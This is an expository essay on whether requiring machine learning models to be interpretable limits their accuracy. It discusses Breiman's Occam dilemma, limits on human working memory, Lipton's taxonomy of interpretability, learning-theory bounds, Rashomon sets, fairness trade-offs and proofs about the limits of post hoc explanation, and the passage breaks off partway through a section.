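# Does requiring machine learning models to be interpretable limit what they can achieve?

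## What the claim says and what its terms mean

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The resulting model takes in facts about a case and returns an output, such as the probability that a patient has a disease. The measurable properties of the input that the model uses are called its features. People either choose these in advance (age, blood pressure) or let the program find them in raw data (a pattern of pixels).

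An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it gets from features to output. Examples include a short decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes/no questions, and a scorecard that adds up a few points. A black-box model runs a computation too complex for a person to follow, even with full access to it. Large neural networks are the usual example.

Some laws require organisations to explain automated decisions, and some researchers want interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. People have long disagreed about whether such requirements limit what machine learning can achieve, and they often mean different things by "interpretable" and "limit".

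### The argument that understanding costs too much

In a 2018 *Wired* essay, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*, and a longer version on Medium, David Weinberger, an author and senior researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that requiring models to be interpretable limits what they can achieve. When people build a model by hand, he observed, they cut the variables down to "a set small enough for our intellects to understand" (quoted in Quartz from the longer version). A learning system doesn't have to do this, so it can produce a model that predicts medical conditions accurately but that nobody can reduce to a size a person could understand. Insisting on understanding the model would mean reducing it anyway, he argued, which would remove the complexity that made it worth using.

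Weinberger still wanted such systems to be governed. He proposed that the public debate what a system should optimise, such as whether a self-driving car should favour speed or safety, and judge it by its overall results, which requires no knowledge of how the network works internally. Quartz pointed out that this fits badly when people need an explanation for a particular result. NASA wants to know why it lost a particular satellite, and a scientist whose algorithm predicts a new material may want to know why that material can exist.

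Even if people can handle only a few variables and learning systems benefit from many, it doesn't follow that any given system needs its complexity. A smaller model might do as well, or a large one might combine its many features in a way that people can follow. The claim therefore needs evidence about actual models, and the earliest well-known evidence predates Weinberger's essay.

The claim comes from the statistician Leo Breiman. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) drew three lessons from the advances in machine learning since the mid-1980s, one of which was that accuracy and simplicity conflict. His comparisons depend on the difference between training error and test error. Training error is a model's error on the training set, the examples used to fit it. It is a poor guide to how well the model will predict new examples, because a flexible enough model can more or less memorise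 the training set, including its accidental patterns. Statisticians therefore hold back a second set of examples, the test set, and measure the model's test error on that.

Breiman's project for the US Environmental Protection Agency is an example of this procedure. The agency wanted to determine whether a chemical compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum alone, which is a record of the weights of the fragments the compound breaks into. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure and used 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. The features were the answers to 1,500 yes/no questions about each spectrum. The resulting decision tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

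Trees did well there, but Breiman found that he could usually do better with a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, each grown with some randomness, that vote on the answer. The forest had a lower test error than a single tree on all ten data sets he tried, though the gain varied a lot. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter recognition set, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a set of diabetes records. Breiman graded the single tree A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. He gave the forest A+ for prediction but F for interpretability, since nobody can trace how a hundred trees arrived at their vote. He called this the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better, and wrote, "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods."

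Breiman supports Weinberger's position less than this suggests. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works, so he still sought understanding but did not require it at the start. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has since responded that the conflict between accuracy and simplicity is not a general rule.

### How many variables a person can handle

Psychologists have measured the human limits that Weinberger assumes. The famous figure of seven comes from tasks rather unlike understanding a model. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) gathered experiments in which people judged stimuli that differed in only one respect. Listeners labelling tones by pitch rarely confused four tones but often confused five or more, and they could sort tones into at most about six classes without error. The limit was about five classes for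 loudness and about four for saltiness, and it averaged about 6.5 across all the stimuli Miller could find.

People can also repeat back about seven unrelated items from memory. Miller suspected that the match between the two sevens was a coincidence, because the memory limit applies to "chunks", familiar units that can hold a little information or a lot. Sidney Smith, an experimenter whose work Miller described, practiced renaming groups of binary digits as single digits until he could repeat about 40 binary digits, compared with nine for his untrained subjects.

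Psychologists still disagree about the size of the memory limit. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compares the psychologist Nelson Cowan's estimate of four chunks with other estimates of five to seven. Its experiments suggest that the tasks used to get the lower estimate take up one unit of capacity with the operation a person has to perform, which would explain part of the difference.

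Working out how variables act together is a different task from holding items in memory. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, placed the limit in the relations among items that a person must consider at once. Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005) tested this in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, using statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. That is an interaction of two variables. If the difference between carrot and chocolate in turn depends on whether the cake has icing, three variables interact, and if all of that depends on whether the cake is rich or low-fat, four do.

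The participants were 30 academics used to reading this sort of data. They looked at graphs of invented interactions and completed sentences that described them. They could not solve the problems one variable at a time, because each variable's effect depended on the others. Accuracy and speed both dropped significantly between three variables and four. With five, performance was no better than chance. Participants said things like "I just lost track", according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report of the study.

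Halford and colleagues concluded from a small sample of thirty people that four variables is about the limit. A later experiment suggests that the limit is less sharp than that result implies. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave a version of the task to 86 students after worked examples and practice. Fifty students solved both four-variable problems, and 63 solved both matched problems built from three-variable interactions. Each problem had four possible answers, so someone guessing would get both right about one time in sixteen. Most of these students could therefore handle four variables, at least with the graphs in front of them and no time limit, but the experiment did not test five.

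These limits apply to deliberate reasoning. Miller saw that recognition works differently. People can identify hundreds of faces and thousands of words, which differ from one another in many attributes at once. In one experiment he described, tones varied in six ways and listeners could tell apart about 150 kinds, though they judged each attribute less accurately than they would have judged it alone. So people do combine many features, but they can't lay out in their heads how they do it.

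Jolly and Chang (2018), in *The Flatland Fallacy*, extend the point to science itself. People who judge school applicants or criminal cases tend to rely on a few factors and ignore or misweigh the rest, and psychologists' own theories of the mind mostly use only two dimensions. Jolly and Chang blame this on the limits of human thought and on habits of training. The evidence about judgment is solid, while their explanation of psychologists' theories is more of an educated guess, though it fits what Weinberger said about models that people build by hand.

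Halford's limit of four variables comes from problems that required people to take in everything at once, whereas a person reads a decision tree one question at a time and may follow a path of six or seven questions without trouble. The experiment therefore doesn't justify the design rule in *An alternative to the black box*, a 2022 machine learning paper, which limits decision trees to three variables beyond the first question on the ground that people can process only four.

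### Many weak features and a simple rule

A worked example shows why extra features can be worth so much. Suppose a question has a yes/no answer, and a model has *n* features that each point to yes or to no. Each feature is right 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin. Suppose also that they are independent: whether one feature is right has no bearing on whether another is. The model counts the features as votes and goes with the majority. For an odd number of features, the probability that the majority is right is the chance that more than half of the votes are right:

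P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · 0.55^*k* · 0.45^(*n*−*k*), summed over *k* from (*n*+1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* features are right. With seven features this comes to about 61%. With 101 it is about 84%, and with 1,001 about 99.9%.

Adding features helps because the average lead of right votes over wrong ones grows faster than the random scatter in that lead. With *n* features, the average lead is 0.1*n*, while the scatter (its standard deviation) grows only like the square root of *n*. Seven features give an average lead of less than one vote and a scatter of nearly three, so the outcome depends mostly on chance. With 1,001 features, the lead is about 100 and the scatter about 32, so the right votes almost always win. Someone who used only as many features as a person can keep in mind would reach about 61% accuracy on a problem that a machine can solve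 almost perfectly.

This result depends mainly on the features being independent, and real features seldom are. If any two features have a correlation of ρ in whether they are right, the scatter grows by a factor of √(1 + (*n*−1)ρ). For 1,001 features, a correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the scatter, and accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 83%. More features of the same sort would never raise it much above 84%. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,001 features reach about 62%, roughly what seven independent ones achieve.

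Breiman found an extreme case in the records of 155 hepatitis patients, each described by 19 variables. Two variables ranked as important in his random forest. Either one alone gave a test error of 14.3%, and using both did no better because they were highly correlated. Using all 19 reduced the error only to 12.3%. So having many features does help, but how much depends on what each one adds to the others, which can't be judged from the number of features.

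The number of features and the complexity of the rule are separate obstacles to understanding, and Weinberger's talk of "variables" treats them as one. The model in the voting example has a simple rule, which is to count the votes and go with the majority, yet nobody could weigh 1,001 votes in their head. In Halford's experiment, the five variables were easy to list, and the difficulty lay in how they combined. Breiman's letters data had only 16 variables, and the single tree and the forest both worked from those 16. The tree's simpler rule made it nine points less accurate than the forest. The chlorine project had 1,500 questions to draw on and still produced a decision tree.

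### What "interpretable" can require

Whether the majority vote of 1,001 features is an interpretable model depends on the definition of "interpretable." In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that most papers never define the term, and he separated several things people mean by it.

The strictest sense of interpretability is simulatability, which means that a person can hold the whole model in mind at once and work through every calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. Lipton thought most people could do this for a linear model (a weighted sum of the features) with 20 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Few would say that anyone could do it with a thousand. Decomposability is less strict. It requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that a person can grasp, even if nobody can hold them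 all in mind together. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, and Lipton noted that no such guarantee existed for deep neural networks. A post hoc explanation is a description, produced after training, of how a black-box model behaves. It might be a sentence in plain English, a heat map over an image or a list of similar cases, and it may not match what the model computes.

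By these standards the big majority vote is not simulatable. It is decomposable if each feature has a plain meaning, and its training method is trivially transparent because it needs no training. Lipton pointed out that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, is no easier to take in than a neural network, so a model's type alone doesn't settle whether it is interpretable. Readable parts can also mislead. The weight that a linear model gives to flu vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

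An interpretability constraint limits the choice of model to a set that someone has judged interpretable. The claim concerns the performance lost by imposing such a constraint, everything else being equal, and this loss depends on the kind of interpretability required. Requiring simulatability rules out nearly every large model. Post hoc explanation rules out none because it leaves the model unchanged, and Lipton counted it as an advantage that predictive performance does not suffer. The risk is instead that the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the model does. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to please people may end up with plausible but misleading ones.

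Weinberger's argument is therefore strong against requiring simulatability but weak against requiring post hoc explanation, because a simplified description of a model does not limit the model unless the simplified version replaces it. Lipton shared part of Weinberger's worry. He wrote that general arguments against black boxes might rule out any model able to match human abilities on complex tasks, and that humans are not transparent in any of these senses either.

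### What "potential" can mean

"Potential" is just as loose. It can mean predictive accuracy (measured by test error), the quality of the decisions people make with a model's help, or the knowledge they gain from it. A model can improve one of these without improving the others.

Lipton describes a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. In the data they were at lower risk, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given these patients less of the treatment that had kept them alive. The rating was accurate for past patients, so test error on data from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger of basing decisions on it.

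What a model achieves can also include the knowledge people gain from it. Breiman distinguished two goals of data analysis, predicting outcomes and extracting information about how nature produces them. An interpretable model can serve the second goal directly. In a study of delays in criminal trials, Breiman explained a large decision tree to a room of Colorado judges. One branch showed longer delays in a particular district, and afterward he heard one judge tell another that he had known those people were dragging their feet.

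But a readable model can also be misleading. On the hepatitis records, logistic regression, a standard method that doctors find easy to interpret, singled out two variables as the most important. A model using just those two had a test error of 22.9%, worse than the 20.6% from predicting that every patient survives. The black-box forest identified the variables that mattered. Breiman concluded that higher accuracy tends to go with more reliable information about the underlying process, so people who want to learn about that process may have reason to start with the less readable model.

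The dispute contains two theses. One is that requiring interpretability lowers performance. The other is that some kind of performance depends on interpretability, because people cannot make good decisions with a model, or learn much from it, unless they understand it. Weinberger's view and Breiman's Occam dilemma fall under the first, while people cite evidence like the pneumonia case for the second. Both can be true, because an interpretable model might make slightly more errors on a test set and still lead to better care if doctors can see when to overrule it. Comparing test errors can show how much accuracy is lost on a given task, but not whether understanding improves decisions, since no one in such a comparison is using the model to decide anything.

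## What learning theory says about restricting a model to an interpretable form

Researchers use statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well a rule learned from examples will do on new ones, to work out when requiring interpretability should reduce accuracy. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) took this approach in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They let H stand for all the models a learning program may choose from and H_I for the ones somebody has judged interpretable, without defining interpretability themselves. They then asked what happens when the program has to choose from H_I.

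Which models count as interpretable can depend on the task and the audience. If H contains decision trees, H_I might contain only the shallow ones. If H contains neural networks, H_I might contain only those with no intermediate layers, which are linear models. The main condition is that people choose H_I without looking at the training set. The results hold for any H_I inside H, even one chosen at random, so they describe the effect of having fewer models to choose from, whether or not anyone understands those models.

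### How a restriction can raise or lower error

The risk of a model *h* is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a new example:

R(*h*) = P[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*]

Here *x* stands for the features and *y* for the right answer, and the example comes at random from the same source as the training set. Nobody can observe the risk directly. The simplest learning program picks the model in H with the lowest training error and hopes that its risk is low too. Dziugaite and colleagues split the risk of the chosen model into two parts:

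risk of chosen model = R\*(H) + [risk of chosen model − R\*(H)]

R\*(H) is the lowest risk of any model in H, and they call it the approximation error. It includes any error that no model could avoid because the outcome is partly random. The part in brackets is the estimation error, which is how much more risk the program's chosen model has than the best model in H because the training set is limited.

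Choosing from H_I instead of H can never lower the approximation error. Every model in H_I is also in H, so the best model in H is at least as good as the best one in H_I.

The restriction never weakens the guarantee on estimation error, however, and often improves it. Suppose that for every model in H, training error and risk are within 2 points of each other. The chosen model's risk is then at most 2 points above its training error. Its training error is no higher than the best model's training error, which is at most 2 points above the best model's risk. So the chosen model's risk is at most 4 points above the best model's. Because H_I is a subset of H, its largest gap between training error and risk can't exceed the largest gap in H, and the same argument gives a guarantee for H_I that is at least as strong.

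The gap depends on the capacity of the class, meaning how many different patterns its models can fit. A standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the class has a model to match every possible set of answers. Straight lines can divide three points on a page in all eight ways (if the points don't lie in a row) but can't divide any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. With *m* training examples and a VC dimension of *d*, the largest gap is very probably no more than a constant times √(*d*/*m*), so using four times as many examples halves this limit.

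A model class's capacity and the readability of its models are separate properties. A class containing one fixed neural network with a billion parameters has a VC dimension of zero, because there is no other model to choose. The class of all decision trees, with no depth limit, can fit almost any pattern. An interpretability constraint reduces estimation error only if it also reduces capacity, and the reduction matters only if estimation error was already a problem.

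Invented numbers show how the two parts trade off. Suppose the best model in H has a risk of 10% and the best in H_I has a risk of 13%. On a small training set, estimation error adds 6 points for H and 1 point for H_I. If both estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples, the results are as follows.

| Training set | Choosing from H | Choosing from H_I |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 + 6 = 16% | 13 + 1 = 14% |
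| 2.8 times as large | 10 + 3.6 = 13.6% | 13 + 0.6 = 13.6% |
| 100 times as large | 10 + 0.6 = 10.6% | 13 + 0.1 = 13.1% |

The interpretable model performs better with the small training set and worse with the large one. If the best model in H_I had also had a risk of 10%, the restriction would never have raised the risk. A constraint can therefore hurt performance, improve it or leave it unchanged, so people who report a trade-off and people who report none can both be right about their own data.

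The gain on small training sets is a weaker argument for *requiring* interpretability than it might seem. A developer under no constraint could fit both models, compare them on held-out data and keep the simple one, so the requirement mostly forces a choice that a careful developer would have made anyway. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends accepting a worse fit to the training data in return for a simpler class of models, because training error is a reliable guide to risk only when capacity is limited. This is true whether or not the world is simple. But the preference he defends depends on how much data there is, while an interpretability requirement stays the same however much data arrives.

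There is also an exception that favours complex models. When the best model in a class makes almost no errors, the class's estimation error can shrink in proportion to *C*/*m* instead of √(*C*/*m*), where *C* is the capacity. Suppose H has a capacity of 100 and contains a nearly perfect model, while H_I has a capacity of 10 and doesn't. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the bound on estimation error is 0.01 for H and about 0.03 for H_I. The larger class then has the better guarantee as well as the lower approximation error. This requires answers that are almost free of noise.

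### When the readable model exists but is hard to find

All of this assumes that the program can find the model with the lowest training error. Dziugaite and colleagues give a textbook example in which it can't when the model must take a readable form. That form is three lists of conditions joined by "or". For example, a hospital might admit a patient who (has a fever and is over 70) or (is short of breath and does not have asthma) or (has low blood pressure and is confused).

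Suppose that some three-term formula of this kind fits the data perfectly. With *n* yes/no features there are at most 27^*n* such formulas, because each of the three lists can include a feature, include its opposite or omit it. That is few enough that the number of examples needed to learn one grows only in proportion to *n*. But computer scientists have proved that no program can reliably produce a good three-term formula in a time that grows polynomially with *n* unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists believe that RP = NP is false, since it would mean that programs using random choices can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

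The difficulty goes away if the program may answer in a different form. Three lists joined by "or" can be rewritten as one longer list joined by "and", in which each entry takes one condition from each of the original lists. The hospital's rule becomes eight entries, starting with "has a fever or is short of breath or has low blood pressure". A program can begin with every possible entry and strike out each one that is false for some patient the hospital admitted. The remaining entries fit the data. With 20 features there are 64,000 possible entries, which a computer can easily handle. But the program may need many more examples, and the final list may be too long for anyone to follow.

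The restriction increases computing time here but not approximation error, since the long form can express any rule that the short form can. The proof concerns the worst case as *n* grows, and the slowdown is smaller in practice. In the benchmark *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a program that searches for the best small decision tree took up to about a hundred times as long as the ordinary method, which picks one question at a time without revising earlier choices.

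### Why a simple model may be among the best

Whether a constraint costs accuracy in the long run depends on the gap between the best model in H and the best one in H_I. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argued that this gap is often small, because many data sets have a great many models that are nearly as good as the best. Breiman had called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. For a class of models F and a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

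{ *f* in F : L(*f*) ≤ L(*f*\*) + θ }

where L is the training error and *f*\* is the model in F with the lowest training error. If the best model is wrong on 10% of the examples and θ is 5 points, every model that is wrong on 15% or fewer belongs to the set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong. Researchers can define the same set using risk in place of training error, and if H_I contains even one member of that version, the restriction raises the approximation error by no more than θ.

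Semenova, Rudin and Parr use an artificial case to show why H_I is likely to include a good model when the Rashomon set is large. Suppose H contains 100,000 models and 1% of them are in the Rashomon set. If H_I were 526 models drawn at random from H, the probability that it included a good one would be above 99%. If only 0.1% of the models were good, H_I would have to contain 5,156 models to reach the same probability.

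Interpretable models aren't drawn at random, and they might all lie in a poor region of H, so the general version of the argument replaces the random draw with two assumptions. The first is that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance *d* of it. The second is that a small change to a model changes its errors only slightly. If the Rashomon set, viewed as a region in a space of models, is packed with non-overlapping balls of radius *d*, each ball contains at least one simple model. The set therefore contains at least as many good simple models as balls. A larger set can fit more balls, which raises this minimum.

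Developers can seldom check these assumptions for their own data, but Semenova, Rudin and Parr offer an indirect sign. On 38 data sets, they found that five standard learning methods tended to perform similarly when the Rashomon ratio was large. A developer who gets similar accuracy from several methods therefore has some reason to look for a simple model, but may not find one.

### How noise comes in

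Many data sets have large Rashomon sets. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attributed this to randomness in the outcomes. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime within two years depends partly on events that nobody can foresee. The paper's argument has four steps.

1. Noise makes each model's error more variable. Take a model that is wrong 5% of the time, and flip 20% of the recorded answers at random. The model now disagrees with the record 23% of the time, and the variance of its errors rises from about 0.05 to 0.18.
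2. Greater variance makes training error a worse guide to risk. Their bound on the gap contains the term √(2σ² log(*N*/*p*)/*n*), where σ² is the largest variance among the good models, *N* is the number of good models, *n* is the number of examples and *p* is the probability that the bound fails. Raising the variance from 0.05 to 0.18 roughly doubles this term.
3. The developer notices that the model does worse on held-out data than in training and switches to a simpler class. When Semenova, Chen and colleagues added noise to four real data sets, the depth of tree that did best on held-out data went down.
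4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best. They proved this for decision trees under certain conditions and found it in calculations on 19 data sets. By the earlier argument, some still simpler models are then likely to be good too.

They also found that noise can enlarge the Rashomon set without any change of class. When they flipped up to a quarter of the answers in 12 data sets, the number of near-best trees increased on average. One reason is that noise shrinks the differences between models' errors. If it flips a share ρ of the answers, a model with error *e* ends up with error ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*e*. In the invented example above, flipping 20% of the answers raises the best models' errors from 10% and 13% to 26% and 27.8%. The gap falls from 3 points to 1.8, so more models fit within any fixed tolerance.

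The gap doesn't close, however, and the term in step 2 shrinks as the number of examples grows. The argument depends mostly on step 3, the only step that compares simple models with complex ones. A large share of good models in the simple class means only that those models perform close to the best *simple* model. Noise therefore makes simple models competitive when data are limited, and how limited depends on the amount of noise. With enough examples, a complex model that captures a real pattern will still perform better. Semenova, Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental so far, with few tight mathematical bounds.

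### Rudin's answer to Breiman

In a 2001 paper, Breiman described both the Rashomon effect, in which a data set has many different good models, and the Occam dilemma, in which one must choose between simplicity and accuracy. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replied that the first generally rules out the second, because some of the many good models are probably simple.

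Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict because he compared random forests with needlessly weak models. One was the linear model, in which risk has to rise or fall in a straight line with each feature. The risk that someone will commit another crime falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line can't describe. A generalized additive model (GAM) can describe this pattern because it adds up one curve per feature, and a person can plot and read each curve. The other weak model was the decision tree as grown by CART, Breiman's own program from 1984. CART chooses one question at a time, so it can miss a better tree. Rudin reports that programs can now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even on large data sets.

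Part of her answer, then, is to broaden what counts as simple to include any model that would fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Adding GAMs and optimised trees to H_I lowers its approximation error, but it also changes the kind of interpretability the reader gets. A GAM with thirty curves is decomposable in Lipton's sense but hardly simulatable, so her answer does little to rebut Weinberger's claim when models must be simulatable.

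Rudin says the argument applies when the outcome is random given the features. It applies much less in computer vision, where the image determines whether a chair is present, or in language, which she also classes as a problem without noise. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both fields, but says that where outcomes are noisy, such networks "haven't made a dent". In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an interview with Scallan (2026), she gives loan decisions, predictions of criminal risk and many healthcare problems as examples where the data are too noisy to support complex models.

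How much noise a problem has depends on which features somebody has recorded. Semenova, Chen and colleagues give the interaction of a patient's genes and diet as a source of randomness in medical outcomes. Its effect is random to a model whose only inputs are age and blood pressure, but might be less so if the inputs include a genome and a food diary. The Rashomon argument compares simple and complex models on the same features, so it doesn't rule out Weinberger's possibility that a system with far more features would predict much better, and that only a complex model could use them.

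Rudin also found that an interpretable model can help people correct the data. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from repair tickets and cable records, some dating from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes in the data, and accuracy improved once the team fixed them. The framework of Dziugaite and colleagues leaves out this benefit because it treats the data as given.

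### How well simple functions approximate complex ones

The Rashomon argument holds only if every good complex model has a simple one close to it. Semenova, Rudin and Parr list supporting results from approximation theory, but one of them shows how hard this condition can be to meet. A decision tree gives a constant output within each region of the feature space, so it approximates a smooth function by a set of steps. With *N* steps and *d* features, the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to *N*^(−1/*d*). Halving it takes twice as many steps with one feature, 1,024 times as many with ten and about a million times as many with twenty. The guarantee covers every smooth function, however awkward, while a real outcome may depend mainly on three or four features and need far fewer steps. Still, whether small trees can replace complex models depends on the data, and the mathematics alone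 doesn't establish that they can.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, asked when a decision tree built from simple questions can imitate a given classifier. They measured a tree's complexity by its depth, the largest number of questions it asks about any case, and they proved that only three situations are possible:

- No tree can imitate the classifier to every desired accuracy.
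- Trees can reach any accuracy, but no limit on their depth holds for all distributions of the data.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

The main example uses a decision tree to approximate a classifier that decides whether a point lies inside a circle. If the tree can test only a point's height on the page, it fails, because points at the same height can be inside or outside the circle. If it can test which side of any straight line a point is on, it can surround the circle with a polygon. When the data crowd around the edge of the circle, the polygon needs more and more sides. But if there is a ring around the circle with no data in it, a polygon whose edges lie within the ring makes no mistakes, so the number of sides never has to grow.

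So there is no intermediate case in which the required depth grows slowly as people ask for more accuracy. This favors interpretable models where the classes are well separated, though the fixed depth may be large. The polygon needs 8 sides if the empty ring is a tenth as wide as the circle's radius, and 71 if it is a thousandth as wide. Bressan and colleagues also don't address how to find the tree. Their second situation shows that a nearby simple model doesn't always exist. It doesn't refute the Rashomon argument, which requires only a simple model within a few points of the best on one particular source of data.

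### When a simple rule is also less fair

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite of Rudin's. They studied rules for selecting people, such as college applicants, and judged each rule by its efficiency, the average merit of those admitted, and its equity, the share of those admitted who come from a disadvantaged group. They proved that every simple rule is "strictly improvable", meaning that some other rule does at least as well on both measures whatever share of applicants the college admits, and better on both for at least one share.

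The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The true merit of every combination of features is known.
- Merit depends on the features alone, so two applicants with the same features have equal merit whichever group they belong to.
- The higher the merit of a combination, the more common it is in the advantaged group relative to the disadvantaged one.
- Every combination occurs in both groups, and no two sets of applicants have the same average merit by coincidence.
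- A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the others, as a short decision tree does, and ranks each cell by its average merit. At least one cell mixes applicants of different merit.

To put numbers on their two-feature example, suppose that half the applicants belong to each group, and that an applicant's merit is 1 with both a good test score and a strong essay, and nearly 0 otherwise. In the advantaged group, 90% have a good score and, independently, 80% have a strong essay. In the disadvantaged group, the figures are 10% and 20%. A college that ignores essays and admits applicants with good scores gets an average merit of 0.74, and 10% of those it admits are from the disadvantaged group.

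The college can do better by first admitting the disadvantaged applicants who have both a good score and a strong essay, who make up 1% of all applicants. If the college has room for 10% of applicants, average merit rises from 0.74 to about 0.76 and the disadvantaged share rises from 10% to about 17%. If it has room for 37%, merit rises by only 0.002 and the disadvantaged share by less than one percentage point.

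Ranking everyone by true merit would not have been an improvement in this strict sense, because at 37% it would be less fair than the simple rule. It would admit exactly the applicants with both qualities, and only 2.7% of them would be disadvantaged. A third rule, which uses the essay for only some applicants and considers group membership, does better than the simple one. A college that may not consider group membership could not adopt it.

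Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved a perhaps more troubling result, that simplifying a rule can create an incentive to discriminate. Among applicants with good scores, 80% of the advantaged group have strong essays, compared with 20% of the disadvantaged group. If the college stops reading essays, group membership helps predict who has a strong one, so a college that cares only about merit now has a reason to prefer the advantaged group, which it didn't have when it read the essays.

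The theorem doesn't cover all interpretable models. A more general version extends it to any rule that ignores group membership and ranks by average merit, as long as the rule gives some applicants of different merit the same score. That would include some scorecards, but not a GAM that gives each combination of features its own, slightly wrong score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that simplification is only one way to make a model interpretable.

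Their theorem is compatible with the Rashomon argument because the two make different assumptions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that true merit is known, which removes estimation error and leaves only the error that a restriction can never lower. The noise argument applies when people have to estimate merit from limited and noisy records. In a file of 500 past applicants, the 1% whom the better rule admits first would be about five people, too few to show reliably that they deserve a separate cell. A rule also counts as "improvable" if it can be improved at all, whereas the Rashomon set allows for a margin, so a simple rule can be within a point of the best and still be improvable.

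The two analyses do differ when data are plentiful, and they also differ on fairness. A Rashomon set defined only by error can contain models that treat the disadvantaged group quite differently, so a small loss of accuracy may come with a larger loss of equity. Semenova, Rudin and Parr see this variety as an opportunity, because a large set may contain a model that is both simple and fair. If that model is simple in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense and their assumptions hold, some more complex rule would still be more efficient and more equitable, though perhaps only slightly.

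## Proofs that a short explanation cannot fully describe a complex model

Developers can produce a post hoc explanation of a model instead of restricting the model itself. The explanation has to be short enough for a person to read and still match what the model does. Several recent proofs concern when it can do both.

*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) compares explanation to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail. Any explanation short of a full list of the model's parameters and internal values leaves something out. Too much information overwhelms people, so an explanation can't grow much, and it has to leave out more as models get larger.

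Sarkar argues informally and measures a model's complexity by its number of parameters. This can be misleading, because a network with a billion parameters might have learned only to count votes. The proofs instead measure the complexity of what the model does.

### The shortest possible description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times is two million characters long, but a one-line program can print it, so its complexity is low. Most strings cannot be shortened much, because there are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2^(*n*−10) programs that are more than 10 bits shorter. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

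Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount. No program can calculate it in general, so it is more useful for proving limits than for measuring actual models.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) defined the complexity K(*f*) of a model *f* as the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as *f* for every input. An explanation *g* is a simpler model meant to imitate *f*. Rao proved that if K(*g*) is clearly smaller than K(*f*), then *g* and *f* disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the program for *g* would also be a program for *f*, so K(*f*) could not be larger than K(*g*).

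This result applies even to a classifier that only answers yes or no. With 30 yes/no features there are about a billion possible cases, so a classifier amounts to a table of a billion answers. The counting argument for strings also applies to these tables, so most of them have no description much shorter than a billion bits.

One disagreement may not matter much, however. Suppose a classifier follows a simple rule except in 1,000 arbitrary cases out of the billion. Listing the exceptions takes more than 20,000 bits, so any much shorter explanation must be wrong somewhere. But the simple rule alone is wrong in only about one case in a million.

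At the other extreme, a classifier's billion answers have no pattern, and allowing errors shortens the explanation much less. By a standard formula from information theory, an explanation that may be wrong in 10% of cases still needs about 53% of the original billion bits. How much allowing a few errors can shorten an explanation therefore depends on the model.

Rao concluded that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The proof shows only that the error can't be zero. In the example with 1,000 exceptions, most people would call the simple rule's error negligible.

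### Adding the model's performance

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a different limit that takes the model's performance into account. They measured performance by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave to the right output. If that probability was 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits. A model certain of the right output has a log perplexity of 0. The bits add up over a longer text, so a model that gives each of 100 words a probability of 1/8 has a log perplexity of 300 bits.

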